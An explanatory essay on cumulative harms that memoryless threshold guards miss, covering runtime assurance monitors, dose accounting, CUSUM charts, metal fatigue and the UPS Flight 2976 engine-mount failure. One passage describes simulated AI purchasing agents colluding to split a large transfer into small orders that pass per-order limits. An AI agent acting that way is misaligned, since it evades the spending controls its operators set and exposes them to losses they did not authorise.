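# Slow and cumulative harms that threshold-based safety guards miss

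## Why a guard without memory cannot limit a total

Slow and cumulative harms build up from many events, each too small to raise concern by itself. Metal cracks after years of ordinary loads, and people lose their hearing in workplaces where no single shift was loud enough to hurt. In both cases, damage accumulates because the harm from each event persists and adds to the harm from later ones.

Many everyday safety devices compare one measurement with one limit and act if the measurement is over it. A relief valve opens at a certain pressure, and a bank's payment system blocks a card purchase above a certain sum. Such a device is a reactive guard, a safety function that acts on the present reading alone and keeps no record of past readings. Its trigger threshold is the value at which it stops, blocks or alarms. Reactive guards work well against sudden large events, but they can miss accumulated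 damage because readings that are each below the threshold can still add up to a harmful total. A better sensor or a quicker reaction does not close this gap.

### The robot at the top of the stairs

The Create 3 is a small wheeled robot from iRobot, the maker of the Roomba. Its documentation, *Reflexes*, describes automatic behaviours that briefly override any command from the user. The bump reflex moves the robot away from an obstacle as soon as it hits one, and the cliff reflex moves it back from the drop at the edge of a staircase. The cliff reflex responds the same way whether the robot has met one cliff that day or fifty.

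The older Roomba 600 series works the same way. In its "Safe" mode, an outside program has full control of the robot, with a few exceptions (iRobot, 2015). If the robot detects a cliff ahead or a dropped wheel, it stops all its motors, and the program can then read the sensors but not drive. ROS's *kobuki_safety_controller*, a software package for another small robot, reverses the robot after a bump or at a cliff and stops it when a wheel drops.

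In each design, a simple guard beneath a more complex controller can overrule it. Control engineers call the general version of this pattern the Simplex architecture. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) lists its parts: a high-performance primary controller that may not have been fully verified, a monitor that detects when a safety limit is about to be breached, and a backup controller with a safe response. In Auto GCAS, which keeps aircraft from flying into the ground, the backup is a predefined roll and pull. The architecture is attractive partly because it lowers costs. Engineers certify the switching module and the backup in advance, as *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) explains, so the advanced controller can go without certification. This matters more as advanced controllers come to include machine learning.

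A guard without memory suits this role well because it is easy to test. Its response depends only on the current reading, so a tester can put the robot at an edge, check that it stops, and expect the same result tomorrow. If the guard kept a record of past readings, the tester would have to test sequences of readings as well as single ones. With ten distinguishable readings, ten tests cover the memoryless guard, but there are a million possible sequences of six readings.

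A guard without memory also reacts quickly, but whether it reacts quickly enough depends on how fast the danger approaches. iRobot's engineers kept the guard on the Create® 3 robot simple by limiting the robot's default speed. *Create® 3 Safety Overrides* gives the default top speed as 0.306 metres per second, although the robot can reach 0.460, because above the default it may not stop in time at a cliff.

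The Simplex design allows a monitor to have memory, so it could track a running total as well as the distance to the nearest wall. In practice, designers have mostly monitored immediate dangers. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes earlier runtime filters as mainly concerned with collisions, drivable area and the feasibility of the next manoeuvre, and adds a check on whether the vehicle's remaining budget is still enough for its mission.

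### Many events just under the limit

Suppose that event number t does harm x(t), that a guard blocks every event whose harm would exceed a threshold τ, and that nothing heals. After N events, each just under τ, the accumulated damage is close to N × τ. The damage can therefore exceed any total L, however large, after slightly more than L/τ such events. The guard will have worked correctly every time, because the threshold limits the harm from each event but not the number of events.

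Keeping the total from N events under L means lowering the threshold τ to L/N, which requires knowing N in advance. The lower threshold also makes the guard block many events that would have been harmless in a quiet period, because it limits each event to the share allowed in the busiest period.

*The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi, 2026) simulates fifty AI agents (programs in which a language model chooses and carries out actions) that place supplier orders for one company. Each agent could spend up to $50,000 per order, with a limit on how often it could order. The company tolerated $250,000 of exposure per trading day, meaning money it could not recover by cancelling or reselling. When a price alert made buying sensible for all fifty agents at once, every purchase passed the per-order limit, but total exposure exceeded the tolerance in all 300 runs and averaged 2.4 times that amount.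 With the same tolerance, ten agents stayed within it, two hundred reached 9.7 times the tolerance and a thousand reached 48 times. From fifty agents to a thousand, exposure grew almost exactly in proportion to their number. Mohammadi chose the simulation's parameters, so a real company's figures would differ, but exposure would still grow in proportion to the number of agents as long as each kept ordering at the same rate.

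Damage often heals, and that changes the result. Let H(t) be the accumulated damage before event t, and let ρ be the fraction of it that is still there when the next event arrives. Then

H(t+1) = ρH(t) + x(t).

Recovery, the rate at which damage heals or somebody repairs it between events, is the missing part, 1 − ρ. Start from an undamaged state and let every event stay below τ. After one event H is below τ, after two it is below τ + ρτ, after three below τ + ρτ + ρ²τ, and so on. For any ρ smaller than 1 this series has a finite sum, so the damage always stays below

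τ/(1 − ρ).

If nine tenths of the damage remains from one event to the next, ρ is 0.9 and the ceiling is 10τ. The total reaches about 6.5τ after ten maximal events and 9τ after twenty-two. If half the damage heals each time, the ceiling is only 2τ. At ρ = 1, where nothing heals, there is no ceiling, as in the earlier result.

If L is the most damage that a person or a part can safely carry, a plain threshold therefore keeps the total under L when τ is no larger than (1 − ρ)L, or when something else, such as a fixed service life, keeps the number of events below L/τ. A threshold is also enough where events beneath it leave no damage, as with the cliff sensor. A robot that has stopped a centimetre short of the stairs a thousand times is in no worse condition than one that has done so once, apart from brake wear. The bumper is less clear, since a thousand soft knocks may well mark the furniture.

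The condition τ ≤ (1 − ρ)L depends on how far apart the events are, because ρ rises as they get closer together. A threshold that meets the condition with a comfortable margin can therefore fail when events become more frequent, even if each one is as small as before. Suppose that ρ is 0.9 for events an hour apart and that healing goes on at a constant rate. If the events now come every half hour, the fraction left over each time is the square root of 0.9, about 0.949, and the ceiling rises from 10τ to about 19.5τ. At ten times the original pace, it is about 95τ.

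The formula also assumes that ρ stays the same no matter how much damage already exists. If damage slows the recovery of a part or person, the real ceiling is higher than τ/(1 − ρ), and there may be no ceiling.

### Dose and budget

The direct remedy is to keep the total. A dose is a running total of exposure in which each event counts according to how much harm it is thought to do:

D = w(x₁) + w(x₂) + … + w(xₙ),

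where w is the weight that turns a reading into an amount of harm. Dose accounting means keeping such a sum for each person, part or asset and acting when it nears a set limit. The budget, B, is the total dose that people may use up before the activity must stop or go to review. Miner's rule for metal fatigue and the noise dose in workplace safety are both sums of this form.

Even the Create 3 has a small example of a guard with memory. Its cliff sensors are all at the front and cannot detect a drop behind it, so the guard has to rely on a record of floor the sensors have already checked. iRobot's engineers let the robot reverse a short way over that floor, but only after it has driven forward. The distance it may reverse grows as it drives forward and shrinks as it backs up. If a user keeps reversing, the robot changes its lights to orange, then brakes, and will not reverse again until it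 has driven forward for a while. Lifting the robot and setting it down elsewhere triggers the limit at once, because the record no longer applies.

In the procurement simulation, Mohammadi gave the fifty agents a shared ledger. Before an order goes out, the ledger counts 52% of its value as a loss, a share that only one order in twenty exceeds, and blocks the order if the total would pass the $250,000 limit. The company stayed within its tolerance in all 300 runs and at every fleet size. Splitting orders did not help attackers much either. When colluding agents broke a $1.5 million transfer into many small orders, the per-order limits let all of it through, while the ledger let through $459,000 regardless of how small the orders were, because the counted loss depends on the orders' total value rather than their number.

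This works better than a low threshold because the agents share the budget. An equal split would give each agent $5,000 of exposure, which at the ledger's rate covers an order of about $9,600. The median order was about $15,000, so more than half of ordinary purchases would fail even on quiet days, when routine demand uses only about 85% of the shared limit.

It also matters when each loss is added to the total. Mohammadi tried a circuit breaker that halts all purchases once the observed loss reaches the tolerance. Because it keeps a total, it is not strictly a reactive guard. With instant information, the loss ended at 1.03 times the tolerance. When the loss figures arrived fifty time steps late, it ended at 2.2 times the tolerance, hardly better than with no total at all. To prevent the step that exceeds the limit, a guard has to include that step in the total before it happens.

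The weak point of any dose is the weight w, which sets the charge. The ledger guarantees that the total charge stays under the budget, but whether the total loss does too depends on whether the charges are right. Mohammadi states that losses can exceed the budget when prices are out of date, orders are mislabelled, or losses assumed to be independent occur together. Cautious weights, on the other hand, leave tolerance unused. Because the ledger charged 52% where the average loss was 25%, the company used only about 48% of its tolerance, and with the budget set equal to the tolerance, only 14% of the orders from the price alert went through. A manager can enlarge the budget to use more of the tolerance, but in the simulation, budgets more than 1.5 times the tolerance raised the risk of an overshoot.

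### CUSUM and the search for a small lasting change

Dose accounting requires a rough idea of how much harm each event does. Often nobody has one, or the problem is drift, a slow change in one direction in a reading, a setting or a behaviour. The task then is to check whether recent readings differ from earlier ones. A trend monitor does this by combining many readings to detect a small, lasting change.

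Factories have worked on this problem for about a century. Their standard tool is the Shewhart chart, named after the engineer Walter Shewhart. It has two limits, three standard deviations above and below the normal mean, and a point outside them prompts an investigation. The standard deviation, σ, measures the usual scatter of readings. The chart is a reactive guard. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, observes that it uses only the current observation and ignores the information in recent history.

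CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, keeps that information. E. S. Page, a statistician at Cambridge, introduced it in 1954 in the journal *Biometrika*. Simply adding up every deviation from the mean would not do, because a sum of random scatter wanders further from zero the longer it runs, even if nothing is wrong. Two changes cure this. The monitor subtracts a small allowance k at every step, so that in normal conditions the sum tends to fall, and it resets the sum to zero whenever it would go negative:

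S(t+1) = max(0, S(t) + x(t) − μ − k).

Here x(t) is the new reading and μ is the reference value, the mean in good conditions. The alarm sounds when S exceeds a limit h. The best k is half the shift one wants to detect, so k should be 0.5σ to detect a lasting rise of one standard deviation. A second sum, with the signs reversed, detects a fall.

*Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a chapter of an online quality-control textbook, gives a worked example. The normal mean is 50 and σ is 5, so the three-sigma limits are 35 and 65. The value of k is 0.5 standard deviations, and h is 5 standard deviations. The first seven readings come from the normal process, and the true mean is about 56.5 from the eighth reading on.

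| Reading | Value | Distance from 50, in σ | S after this reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.2 | −1.96 | 0 |
| 2 | 56.2 | 1.24 | 0.74 |
| 3 | 51.2 | 0.25 | 0.49 |
| 4 | 60.7 | 2.14 | 2.13 |
| 5 | 45.2 | −0.95 | 0.67 |
| 6 | 49.8 | −0.03 | 0.14 |
| 7 | 52.5 | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| 8 | 59.8 | 1.95 | 1.59 |
| 9 | 59.5 | 1.89 | 2.99 |
| 10 | 59.3 | 1.86 | 4.35 |
| 11 | 55.7 | 1.14 | 4.98 |
| 12 | 57.2 | 1.43 | 5.91 |

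At reading 8 the deviation is 1.95. Subtracting the allowance of 0.5 leaves 1.45, which is added to the sum S. Four more similar readings take S past 5 and trigger the alarm at reading 12, the fifth after the change. No reading comes near 65. The highest, 60.7, came before the change, so any single-reading threshold low enough to catch the later values would also have flagged a normal one.

That is one run, with a shift somewhat larger than one standard deviation. The table below, from the same chapter, gives averages over many runs. The first row shows the average number of readings between false alarms (higher is better), and the other rows show the average number of readings from a real change to an alarm (lower is better).

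| Lasting shift in the mean | Three-sigma limit | CUSUM (k = 0.5, h = 5) |
|---|---|---|
| None (false alarms) | 370 | 465 |
| 0.5σ | 155 | 38 |
| 1σ | 44 | 10 |
| 2σ | 6.3 | 4.0 |
| 3σ | 2.0 | 2.6 |
| 5σ | 1.0 | 1.7 |

The plain three-sigma limit takes about 44 readings on average to detect a shift of one standard deviation, while the CUSUM takes about 10. After such a shift, each reading has about a 2.3% chance of passing the limit, and 1 divided by 0.0228 is 44. The CUSUM gains on average 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 per reading, so it needs about ten readings to reach 5. It also produces fewer false alarms than the plain limit. The plain limit is faster for jumps of three standard deviations or more, so practitioners often run the two together.

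Bourazas shows that the three-sigma limit is a CUSUM with k = 3σ and h = 0. It alarms at the first positive value, so it never accumulates anything. Since k is half the shift a CUSUM is designed to detect, this chart is the best possible one for detecting shifts of six standard deviations.

"Best" here means the shortest average delay for a given rate of false alarms, under the worst possible readings before the change. *Quickest Change Detection* (2012) credits Gary Lorden with proving that CUSUM approaches this optimum as false alarms become rare, and George Moustakides with proving that CUSUM attains it exactly. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021) calls the criterion pessimistic because it assumes the least favourable history. The guarantee holds only for the shift the designer assumed when choosing k.

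The exponentially weighted moving average, a close relative of CUSUM, updates a value z by the rule z(new) = λx + (1 − λ)z(old), where x is the latest reading and λ is its weight. This is the recovery equation with ρ = 1 − λ, up to a constant factor, so a monitor with λ = 0.1 that runs on exposures tracks the accumulated damage of something that keeps nine tenths of its damage from one event to the next. It detects shifts about as well as CUSUM does. With λ = 0.2 and limits that give the same rate of false alarms, it also takes about ten readings to find a shift of one standard deviation.

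### What a trend monitor costs

One false alarm in 465 readings is rare for a single gauge. But a plant with a thousand gauges, each read once a day, would get about two false alarms every day, and people soon learn to ignore an alarm that is usually wrong. Raising h makes false alarms much rarer and detection only slightly slower. In Bourazas's table for a monitor that looks only for upward shifts, with k at 0.5, raising h from 3.5 to 5.07 lengthens the interval between false alarms from 200 readings to 1,000. By the rule of thumb above, the same change delays detection of a shift of one standard deviation by about three readings.

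These figures assume that successive readings are independent, but readings taken close together seldom are. For example, a warm minute tends to follow another warm minute. When neighbouring readings had a correlation of 0.5, the monitor designed to give a false alarm every 200 readings gave one every 38. With a correlation of −0.5 it gave one every 743, which means it had become too conservative. The usual remedy is to model the correlation first and run CUSUM on the residuals.

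The reference value is a harder requirement to meet. Someone has to estimate μ and σ from a period before the drift began, or the monitor will treat part of the drift as normal. It will also treat a harm that was present from the start as normal. CUSUM detects changes, so it will miss the damage to a part that carries the same harmful load on every flight until it breaks, and someone has to count that part's flights instead.

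## Metal fatigue: the engine mount of UPS Flight 2976

Repeated loading can break a metal part even when each load is far smaller than the one that would snap it in a single pull. Engineers call this fatigue. After enough loadings, a tiny crack forms where stress concentrates, at a hole, a groove or a scratch, and later loadings lengthen it. The part keeps working, usually with no outward sign of damage, until too little sound metal remains to carry the load, and then the rest breaks all at once. Aircraft structures take many of their heaviest loads around take-off and landing, so airlines measure a structure's age in cycles, one cycle being a take-off and a landing.

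Metal does not heal, so ρ is 1 in the recovery equation and only repair, replacement or retirement limits the total harm. Fatigue damage also builds up faster than in the simple form of that equation, because each cycle does more harm as the damage grows, just as a long crack lengthens faster than a short one.

### Miner's rule

In the 1850s and 1860s the German railway engineer August Wöhler loaded axles over and over until they broke. The lighter the load, the more repetitions an axle survived. Tests of this kind give, for each size of load, the number of cycles N to failure. A real part meets a mixture of loads, and the usual way to combine them is Miner's rule, which the American engineer Milton Miner published in 1945. If a part has been through n cycles of a load that would break it after N, it has used up the fraction n/N of its life, and the fractions add:

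D = n₁/N₁ + n₂/N₂ + … = Σ n/N.

D is a dose to which each cycle adds 1/N, and failure is expected when D reaches 1. The figures below are for a hypothetical part after 20,000 flights.

| Load | Cycles to failure at this load alone (N) | Cycles so far (n) | n/N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take-off, once per flight | 50,000 | 20,000 | 0.40 |
| Ordinary gust, ten per flight | 1,000,000 | 200,000 | 0.20 |
| Hard landing, one flight in 500 | 2,000 | 40 | 0.02 |
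| Total | | | 0.62 |

At this rate, D reaches 1 after about 32,000 flights. A guard that flagged only hard landings would have triggered 40 times and missed 97% of the damage.

The rule is only approximate. It ignores the order of the loads, although an early heavy load can start a crack that lighter loads then extend. In laboratory tests, parts have failed at sums well below 1 and well above it. The weights are also very sensitive to stress, because in many parts N falls with roughly the fifth power of the stress. If a neighbouring component fails and raises the take-off stress by 20%, N for take-off drops from 50,000 to about 20,000. The airline's count of flights will still be right, but each take-off will use up about two and a half times as much of the part's life as the airline calculated.

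### Paris's law and the inspection interval

Miner's rule never mentions a crack. Paris's law, which the American engineer Paul Paris and his colleagues proposed in the early 1960s, describes how fast one grows:

da/dN = C(ΔK)^m, with ΔK = YΔσ√(πa).

Here a is the length of the crack, da/dN is its growth per cycle, and ΔK measures how strongly each cycle loads the crack tip. Δσ is the swing in stress during the cycle, and Y corrects for the shape of the part and the crack. C and m come from tests on the metal, and m is often between 3 and 4.

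Take m = 4. The growth rate then rises with a², so a crack of twice the length grows four times as fast. Adding up the cycles that a crack needs to grow from a₁ to a₂ gives

N = B(1/a₁ − 1/a₂),

where B is a constant that collects C, Y and the stress. Suppose that B is 10,000 with lengths in millimetres, that the part leaves the factory with a 0.5 mm flaw, that inspectors can find a crack of 2 mm, and that the part breaks at 10 mm. The crack needs 15,000 cycles to reach 2 mm and only 4,000 more to reach 10 mm. For almost four fifths of its life nobody can find it.

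The crack is detectable only during those last 4,000 cycles, so the inspection interval has to be shorter than that. Engineers usually want at least two chances to find a crack, which here means inspecting every 2,000 cycles. If each inspection finds the crack nine times out of ten, and the misses are independent, both miss it once in a hundred. Inspectors who rely on the naked eye and find nothing shorter than 5 mm have a detection window of only 1,000 cycles, so they would have to look every 500. Higher stress also shortens the window, because B falls with the fourth power of Δσ. With 20% more stress, the window for a 2 mm crack is about 1,900 cycles, so a crack could become detectable and then fatal between two inspections 2,000 cycles apart.

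The first inspection usually has a separate limit, called the inspection threshold. Engineers calculate either the fatigue life or the time an assumed factory flaw would take to become critical, then divide by a safety factor. In the example, the flaw takes 19,000 cycles to become critical, so a safety factor of two puts the first inspection at 9,500 cycles.

The safety factor has to cover wide scatter in fatigue life. Nominally identical specimens tested under the same load in the same laboratory commonly differ in life by a factor of two or more. If the median life is 30,000 cycles and the base-10 logarithm of life has a standard deviation of 0.15, which is moderate for metal parts, one part in a thousand fails before about 10,300 cycles. The spread is wider in service because aircraft differ in loads, maintenance and part quality. An early failure in service may therefore be due to chance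 variation or to something the calculation left out.

### The accident of 4 November 2025

The left engine of UPS Flight 2976 came off the wing as the plane was taking off from Louisville, Kentucky, for Honolulu. The aircraft, a three-engined MD-11 freighter registered N259UP, climbed about 30 feet, struck a warehouse roof and crashed in an industrial area. Three crew members and 12 people on the ground died, one of them 51 days later, according to Jennifer Homendy (2026), in *Opening Remarks at the NTSB Investigative Hearing on UPS Flight 2976*. Homendy chairs the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates air accidents. The agency's preliminary report, published before the last death, lists 14 deaths.

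Each wing engine of an MD-11 hangs from a pylon. The rear of the pylon has two metal lugs, one behind the other, and a single spherical bearing sits in the holes of both. The bearing is a steel ball inside a ring called the race, and a bolt through the ball holds the pylon to a fork on the wing.

The bearing race failed first, then the lugs. The NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Investigative Update* describes fatigue cracks that started around the race's whole inner circumference, at the edge of a groove. Fatigue accounted for about 75% of the broken surface, and overload for the rest. The NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* describes fatigue cracks at both of the aft lug's fractures and at one of the forward lug's two. The forward lug's other fracture was entirely from overload. The lugs broke as the nose came up, when the tension on them was highest.

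The flight recorder, which stored about 450 measurements, showed nothing unusual in the aircraft or its engines until the left engine's readings failed, about 20 seconds before the end of the data. Protection against a cracked mount depended on maintenance on the ground. UPS required two visual inspections of the mount every 72 months, and mechanics had last done both on 28 October 2021. They had also greased the pylon's spherical bearings on 18 October 2025, 17 days before the crash.

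A visual inspection of this kind is a reactive guard with a very late trigger threshold. With the pylon on the wing, the wing fork hides the bearing, so mechanics could only look for a race that stuck out beyond the face of a lug. A race sticks out only after it has cracked all the way round and split in two. The inspection therefore could not detect the cracks while they were growing, and once the race had split, up to six years could pass before anybody looked.

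### Ten earlier failures

Bearing races had broken on other MD-11s before N259UP. NTSB staff found nine operator reports covering ten earlier failures, according to AVweb's account of the May 2026 public hearing, *NTSB: Tuesday Focuses On MD-11 Pylon Bearing Reports*. Aviation Week & Space Technology's *UPS Accident Probe Finds Trail Of Missed Clues* (2026) gives the fullest history. A former Boeing safety engineer, writing for AVweb, adds cycle counts for the early cases.

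| When | Cycles | What mechanics found |
|---|---|---|
| July 2002 | 8,515 | Race in two pieces, forward lug bent, a gap of 0.032 inches between the lug tops |
| August 2007 | 8,663 | Broken race on a FedEx aircraft |
| September 2007 | 6,058 | Broken race and a cracked lug |
| October 2008 and February 2009 | 11,172 and 13,650 | Three more bearing reports, one with the lugs 0.027 inches apart |
| 2017 | not given | Deformed lug |
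| June 2020 to December 2022 | not given | Three more bearing failures |

Boeing, which had bought the MD-11's designer McDonnell Douglas in 1997, knew of seven of the ten. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, knew of four. Only two were known to both, and neither knew of the latest, which was on a FedEx aircraft in December 2022. Nobody had a complete list until the NTSB made one after the crash.

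FAA witnesses told the hearing that trends were hard to find in the agency's database of service difficulties because of sparse entries and inconsistent part names and codes. Boeing alone sends the FAA about 4,000 safety reports a year under a separate agreement, and only 50 to 100 of them lead to mandatory action. Boeing put two of the bearing failures through its formal safety review, and filed the later one as an extension of the earlier one. According to Aviation Week & Space Technology, repeated occurrences would now open several cases, which could prompt the FAA to start its own review.

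A better count of broken bearings might still have changed little. Boeing had judged that a broken bearing did not endanger the aircraft, which amounts to giving each failure a weight of zero in a cumulative dose, so the total would stay at zero however many were counted. The count of damaged lugs was more informative. By February 2009, at least three of the six known failures had come with a bent or cracked lug. This damage was observed directly in the structure that held the engine on, and it was evidence against Boeing's judgement.

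For the related DC-10, by contrast, one operator's report of a crack in the upper flange of the pylon's aft bulkhead bracket led the FAA to require a pylon inspection across the DC-10 and MD-10 models. One report was enough because everyone already considered the cracked part important.

### The lug that was supposed to hold

After the failure of September 2007, Boeing's internal safety board made the decisive judgement that the problem was "not a safety issue". Documents given to the NTSB record the board's three reasons. An analysis of a lug crack showed "practically no growth". If one lug failed, the other would carry the load. Mechanics also looked at the assembly every 30 months, because general and detailed visual inspections alternated, each due every 60 months.

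The claim about crack growth depends on the stress assumed in the analysis. By Paris's law, a crack that might hardly grow for decades in a lightly loaded lug may grow quickly under a higher load. Several of the earlier incidents had indicated that a damaged race changes how the lugs share the load. An analysis that assumed a sound bearing would therefore have used the wrong stress for a lug around a damaged one. The loads Boeing's engineers used are not publicly known.

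Boeing's second argument was redundancy, which only helps if the two parts fail for separate reasons. If each of two lugs had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of cracking, both would crack in one aircraft out of a million. But the lugs shared a bearing, and a broken race can damage both at once, so the chance of losing both may be close to the chance of losing one. The wreckage fits this, because both lugs had fatigue cracks before the final break. The second lug was therefore already weakened when it had to take the full load. This kind of redundancy also requires someone to find the first broken lug before the second one breaks.

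UPS's programme set both inspections at 72-month intervals, and mechanics had last done them on the same day, so the actual gap between inspections was nearly two and a half times the 30 months that Boeing had counted on. Boeing's argument and UPS's schedule may each have seemed reasonable alone, but the argument relied on more frequent inspections than UPS had scheduled.

The design had no backup if the lugs failed. *UPS Crash Hearing Scrutinizes MD-11 Design Component* (Godlewski) reports that, according to Boeing officials, the designers had not considered complete separation of the pylon from the wing. In 1979, American Airlines Flight 191, a DC-10 from the same aircraft family, had lost an engine and pylon at take-off and crashed, killing 273 people. Investigators traced that accident to maintenance damage, so it gave no warning about the bearing. But Jeff Guzzetti, a former investigator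 for both the FAA and the NTSB, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that a 1980 McDonnell Douglas bulletin had called failures of the bearing's race a "safety of flight condition". In 2011, Boeing told operators that such failures were not a safety of flight condition.

### Which parts counted as critical

US rules require the strictest fatigue analysis for a principal structural element, a part whose failure could bring down the aircraft. Published accounts disagree about which parts of the mount had this status. The former Boeing engineer in AVweb wrote that the MD-11's lugs did not all have it and ranked as secondary structure. But Boeing testified that the lugs were principal structural elements and the bearing was not, according to AVweb's *NTSB Hearing Turns To MD-11 Pylon Design*. Rohr, the pylon's supplier, had classified them the same way when it analysed the structure during development.

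The testimony is the better guide. The NTSB's two written reports do not use the term, but the maintenance tasks in the preliminary report match the testimony. The lugs had a special detailed inspection with a cycle limit. For the bearing, the report lists lubrication and visual inspections of the whole mount, but no cycle limit.

An FAA witness told the hearing that the bearing should have had the higher status too, because its failure could reduce the fatigue strength of the lugs. STAT Times' *NTSB hearing reveals prior warnings before fatal UPS MD-11 crash* (2026) reports that Boeing has since accepted this, although the article draws heavily on a law firm that represents victims' families. Under the old classification, engineers tracked cumulative fatigue in the lugs but not in the bearing, even though a bearing failure would make their figures for the lugs wrong.

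### What UPS, Boeing and the FAA say

In its defence, UPS says it acted on what Boeing told it. Boeing wrote to operators in May 2008 and again in February 2011. Both times it chose a service letter, which manufacturers generally use for information, over a service bulletin, which signals a more serious problem. It recommended a redesigned bearing without the groove but did not forbid the old type as a replacement. It did not mention lug damage in either letter. UPS reviewed both and decided it did not need to act. David Springer, a senior director of engineering at UPS, testified that the airline had relied on the available data and on the judgment about whether the problem was critical to safety.

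The inspection instructions are in dispute. Boeing added a check for protruding races to the MD-11 maintenance manual. In its submission to the NTSB, described in a July 2026 Associated Press report carried by WTOP, UPS pointed out that Boeing never added the check to the federally approved maintenance schedule, which would have made it compulsory. Chris Hentz of ST Engineering San Antonio Aerospace, which did the 2021 inspections, said UPS asked its mechanics to look for corrosion, not signs of bearing failure. UPS and ST Engineering both noted that, in a single letter, Boeing had called the existing inspections sufficient and called for changes to them.

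One of the bearing failures of 2008 and 2009 was on a UPS aircraft, which weakens UPS's account. The airline knew that races broke. It says it did not know that a broken race could damage the lugs, but Boeing did know this from other operators.

Boeing's witnesses could not explain the early decisions. The company no longer has its analysis of the 2002 failure, the first in the series. Scott Hirsch, a senior director of fleet operations, said he did not understand how his predecessors had chosen which incidents to report to the FAA, and that all of the incidents would qualify for reporting by today's standards.

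Speaking for the FAA, Melanie Violette described a misunderstanding about how severe a bearing failure could be. She said the safety process never considered that the September 2007 aircraft had a cracked lug, and that this information might have changed the conclusion. Her account seems to conflict with Boeing's reference to an analysis of a lug crack. Both could be true if the analysis dealt with a hypothetical crack and the FAA never learned of the real one, but the published accounts do not settle this.

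Guzzetti thinks Boeing, UPS, the FAA and the maintenance firm all share some responsibility. The public record supports him, though Boeing seems to have had the largest share of the missing information.

### Would the old threshold have prevented the crash?

The special detailed inspection of the lugs was originally due at 19,900 cycles. In 2014 Boeing applied to raise the inspection thresholds for 104 principal structural elements, including the lugs, so that airlines could combine major maintenance tasks and keep aircraft out of service for less time. The FAA agreed. The new threshold for the lugs was 29,260 cycles according to press accounts and 29,200 according to the NTSB's preliminary report. The change raised the lugs' threshold by 47% in a single step, whereas in the case of Flight 261, Alaska Airlines lengthened its intervals in several steps.

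Boeing justified the new threshold with a fatigue life calculated from certification data. Homendy objected at the hearing that none of the aircraft in the early reports had reached 19,900 cycles when their bearings failed, and that "seemingly no one looked at these in-service failures". An FAA witness replied that the agency relies on the applicant for the data. The Associated Press counts seven failures before the change and three after it. The dates in the table indicate six before the application, one in 2017, and three from 2020 on. Either way, Boeing had in-service evidence it could have checked the calculation against, including a lug crack at less than a third of the old limit.

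N259UP had flown 21,043 cycles when it crashed. Under the old threshold, the inspection would have come due 1,143 cycles earlier, and the Associated Press concluded that the aircraft should have had a thorough check by then. The MD-11 received its certificate in 1990, so N259UP had averaged at least 600 cycles a year. At that pace, the inspection would have come due less than two years before the crash and after the last visual inspection. It would have used nondestructive testing, which can find cracks the eye cannot see. Mechanics who opened the joint to do this would very probably have noticed a race in two pieces.

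The NTSB has not published an estimate of when the race broke or how fast the lug cracks grew, so it is unknown whether the race was already in two pieces. If it broke after 19,900 cycles, inspectors could have found two sound lugs and passed the mount, since the task covered the lugs and not the bearing. The aircraft of September 2007 went from new to a broken race and a cracked lug in 6,058 cycles, so 1,143 cycles could conceivably be enough for the last part of that process. There is a good chance that the old threshold would have saved this aircraft, but nobody can yet be sure.

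The old threshold was also inadequate for protecting the fleet. In the early reports with known cycle counts, mechanics found the damage between 6,058 and 13,650 cycles, so an inspection at 19,900 would have come too late for all of those aircraft. N259UP could have benefited from it only because its mount had lasted unusually long. Other aircraft lasted longer still. FedEx had MD-11s with 24,000 cycles and no visible problem, according to FreightWaves' *FedEx’s MD-11 comeback to start with short cargo flight to Miami*. These figures are the ages of the aircraft when they were inspected, not the exact lives of their bearings, but they suggest that bearing life varies by a factor of about four, which is too much for a single inspection late in life to be adequate.

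UPS said at the hearing that it could have checked the bearings every day without detecting a failure (Z93 Country, 2026). Homendy cut the question off as speculative. The fleet checks after the crash weaken UPS's claim. They found protruding races on three of UPS's 26 MD-11s and on one DC-10, so people who looked for this sign could find it, at least with the methods used in those checks.

### New limits for the bearing

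The FAA grounded the MD-11 on 8 November 2025 and extended the order to the DC-10 and MD-10 six days later. Its *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2025) prohibits flight until operators have inspected and corrected each aircraft using an FAA-approved method, but it sets no replacement interval. Kulisch's *FAA clears grounded MD-11s for return to service* reports that the interval came with the repair procedure that Boeing developed and the FAA approved in May 2026. FedEx then resumed flying its MD-11s, but UPS had already retired all of its own.

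The new procedure gives the bearing its own limit. Airlines must replace it every 4,000 cycles, about a third sooner than the earliest recorded failure, with a version that has a thicker ring and no groove. Because the number of cycles these parts last varies widely, that margin would be thin if replacement were the only defence. Mechanics must also inspect the bearing every 450 cycles with eddy-current testing, which detects cracks by how they disturb an electric current in the metal. The inspections add about eight chances to find a crack during each bearing's life, and they do not depend on the calculated life being right.

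The cause of the accident is still not official. The NTSB (2026) said in its closing remarks at the hearing that it hoped to have answers by May 2027, and it does not appear to have published its final report as of early October 2026.

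## Maintenance intervals lengthened step by step: Alaska Airlines Flight 261

Alaska Airlines lengthened two maintenance intervals on its MD-80s in several steps between 1987 and 1996, and on one aircraft a vital part wore out between two checks. That aircraft, an MD-83 flying from Puerto Vallarta in Mexico to San Francisco and Seattle as Flight 261, dived into the Pacific off California on 31 January 2000, killing all 88 people on board.

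### A steel screw in a bronze nut

The tailplane of an MD-80 sits on top of the fin. Two hinges hold it at the back, and a single jackscrew holds it at the front. The jackscrew is a threaded steel rod that passes through a nut on the fin. A motor turns the screw, which moves up or down through the nut and tilts the tailplane, trimming the aircraft's nose up or down. The nut is made of a softer aluminium bronze, so its threads, about 0.15 inches thick when new, take nearly all the wear. Grease slows this wear. In laboratory tests described in the NTSB's *Loss of Control and Impact with Pacific Ocean, Alaska Airlines Flight 261* (2003), dry bronze wore roughly ten times as fast as greased bronze.

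The designers calculated that the jackscrew could carry its load with 90% of the threads gone. They also gave it two separate spirals of thread, so that one could hold if the other failed. But both spirals carry load on every flight and share the same grease, so they wear together. The FAA's *McDonnell Douglas MD-83* acknowledges that the dual thread gives no redundancy against wear. The designers did not plan for the loss of all the threads.

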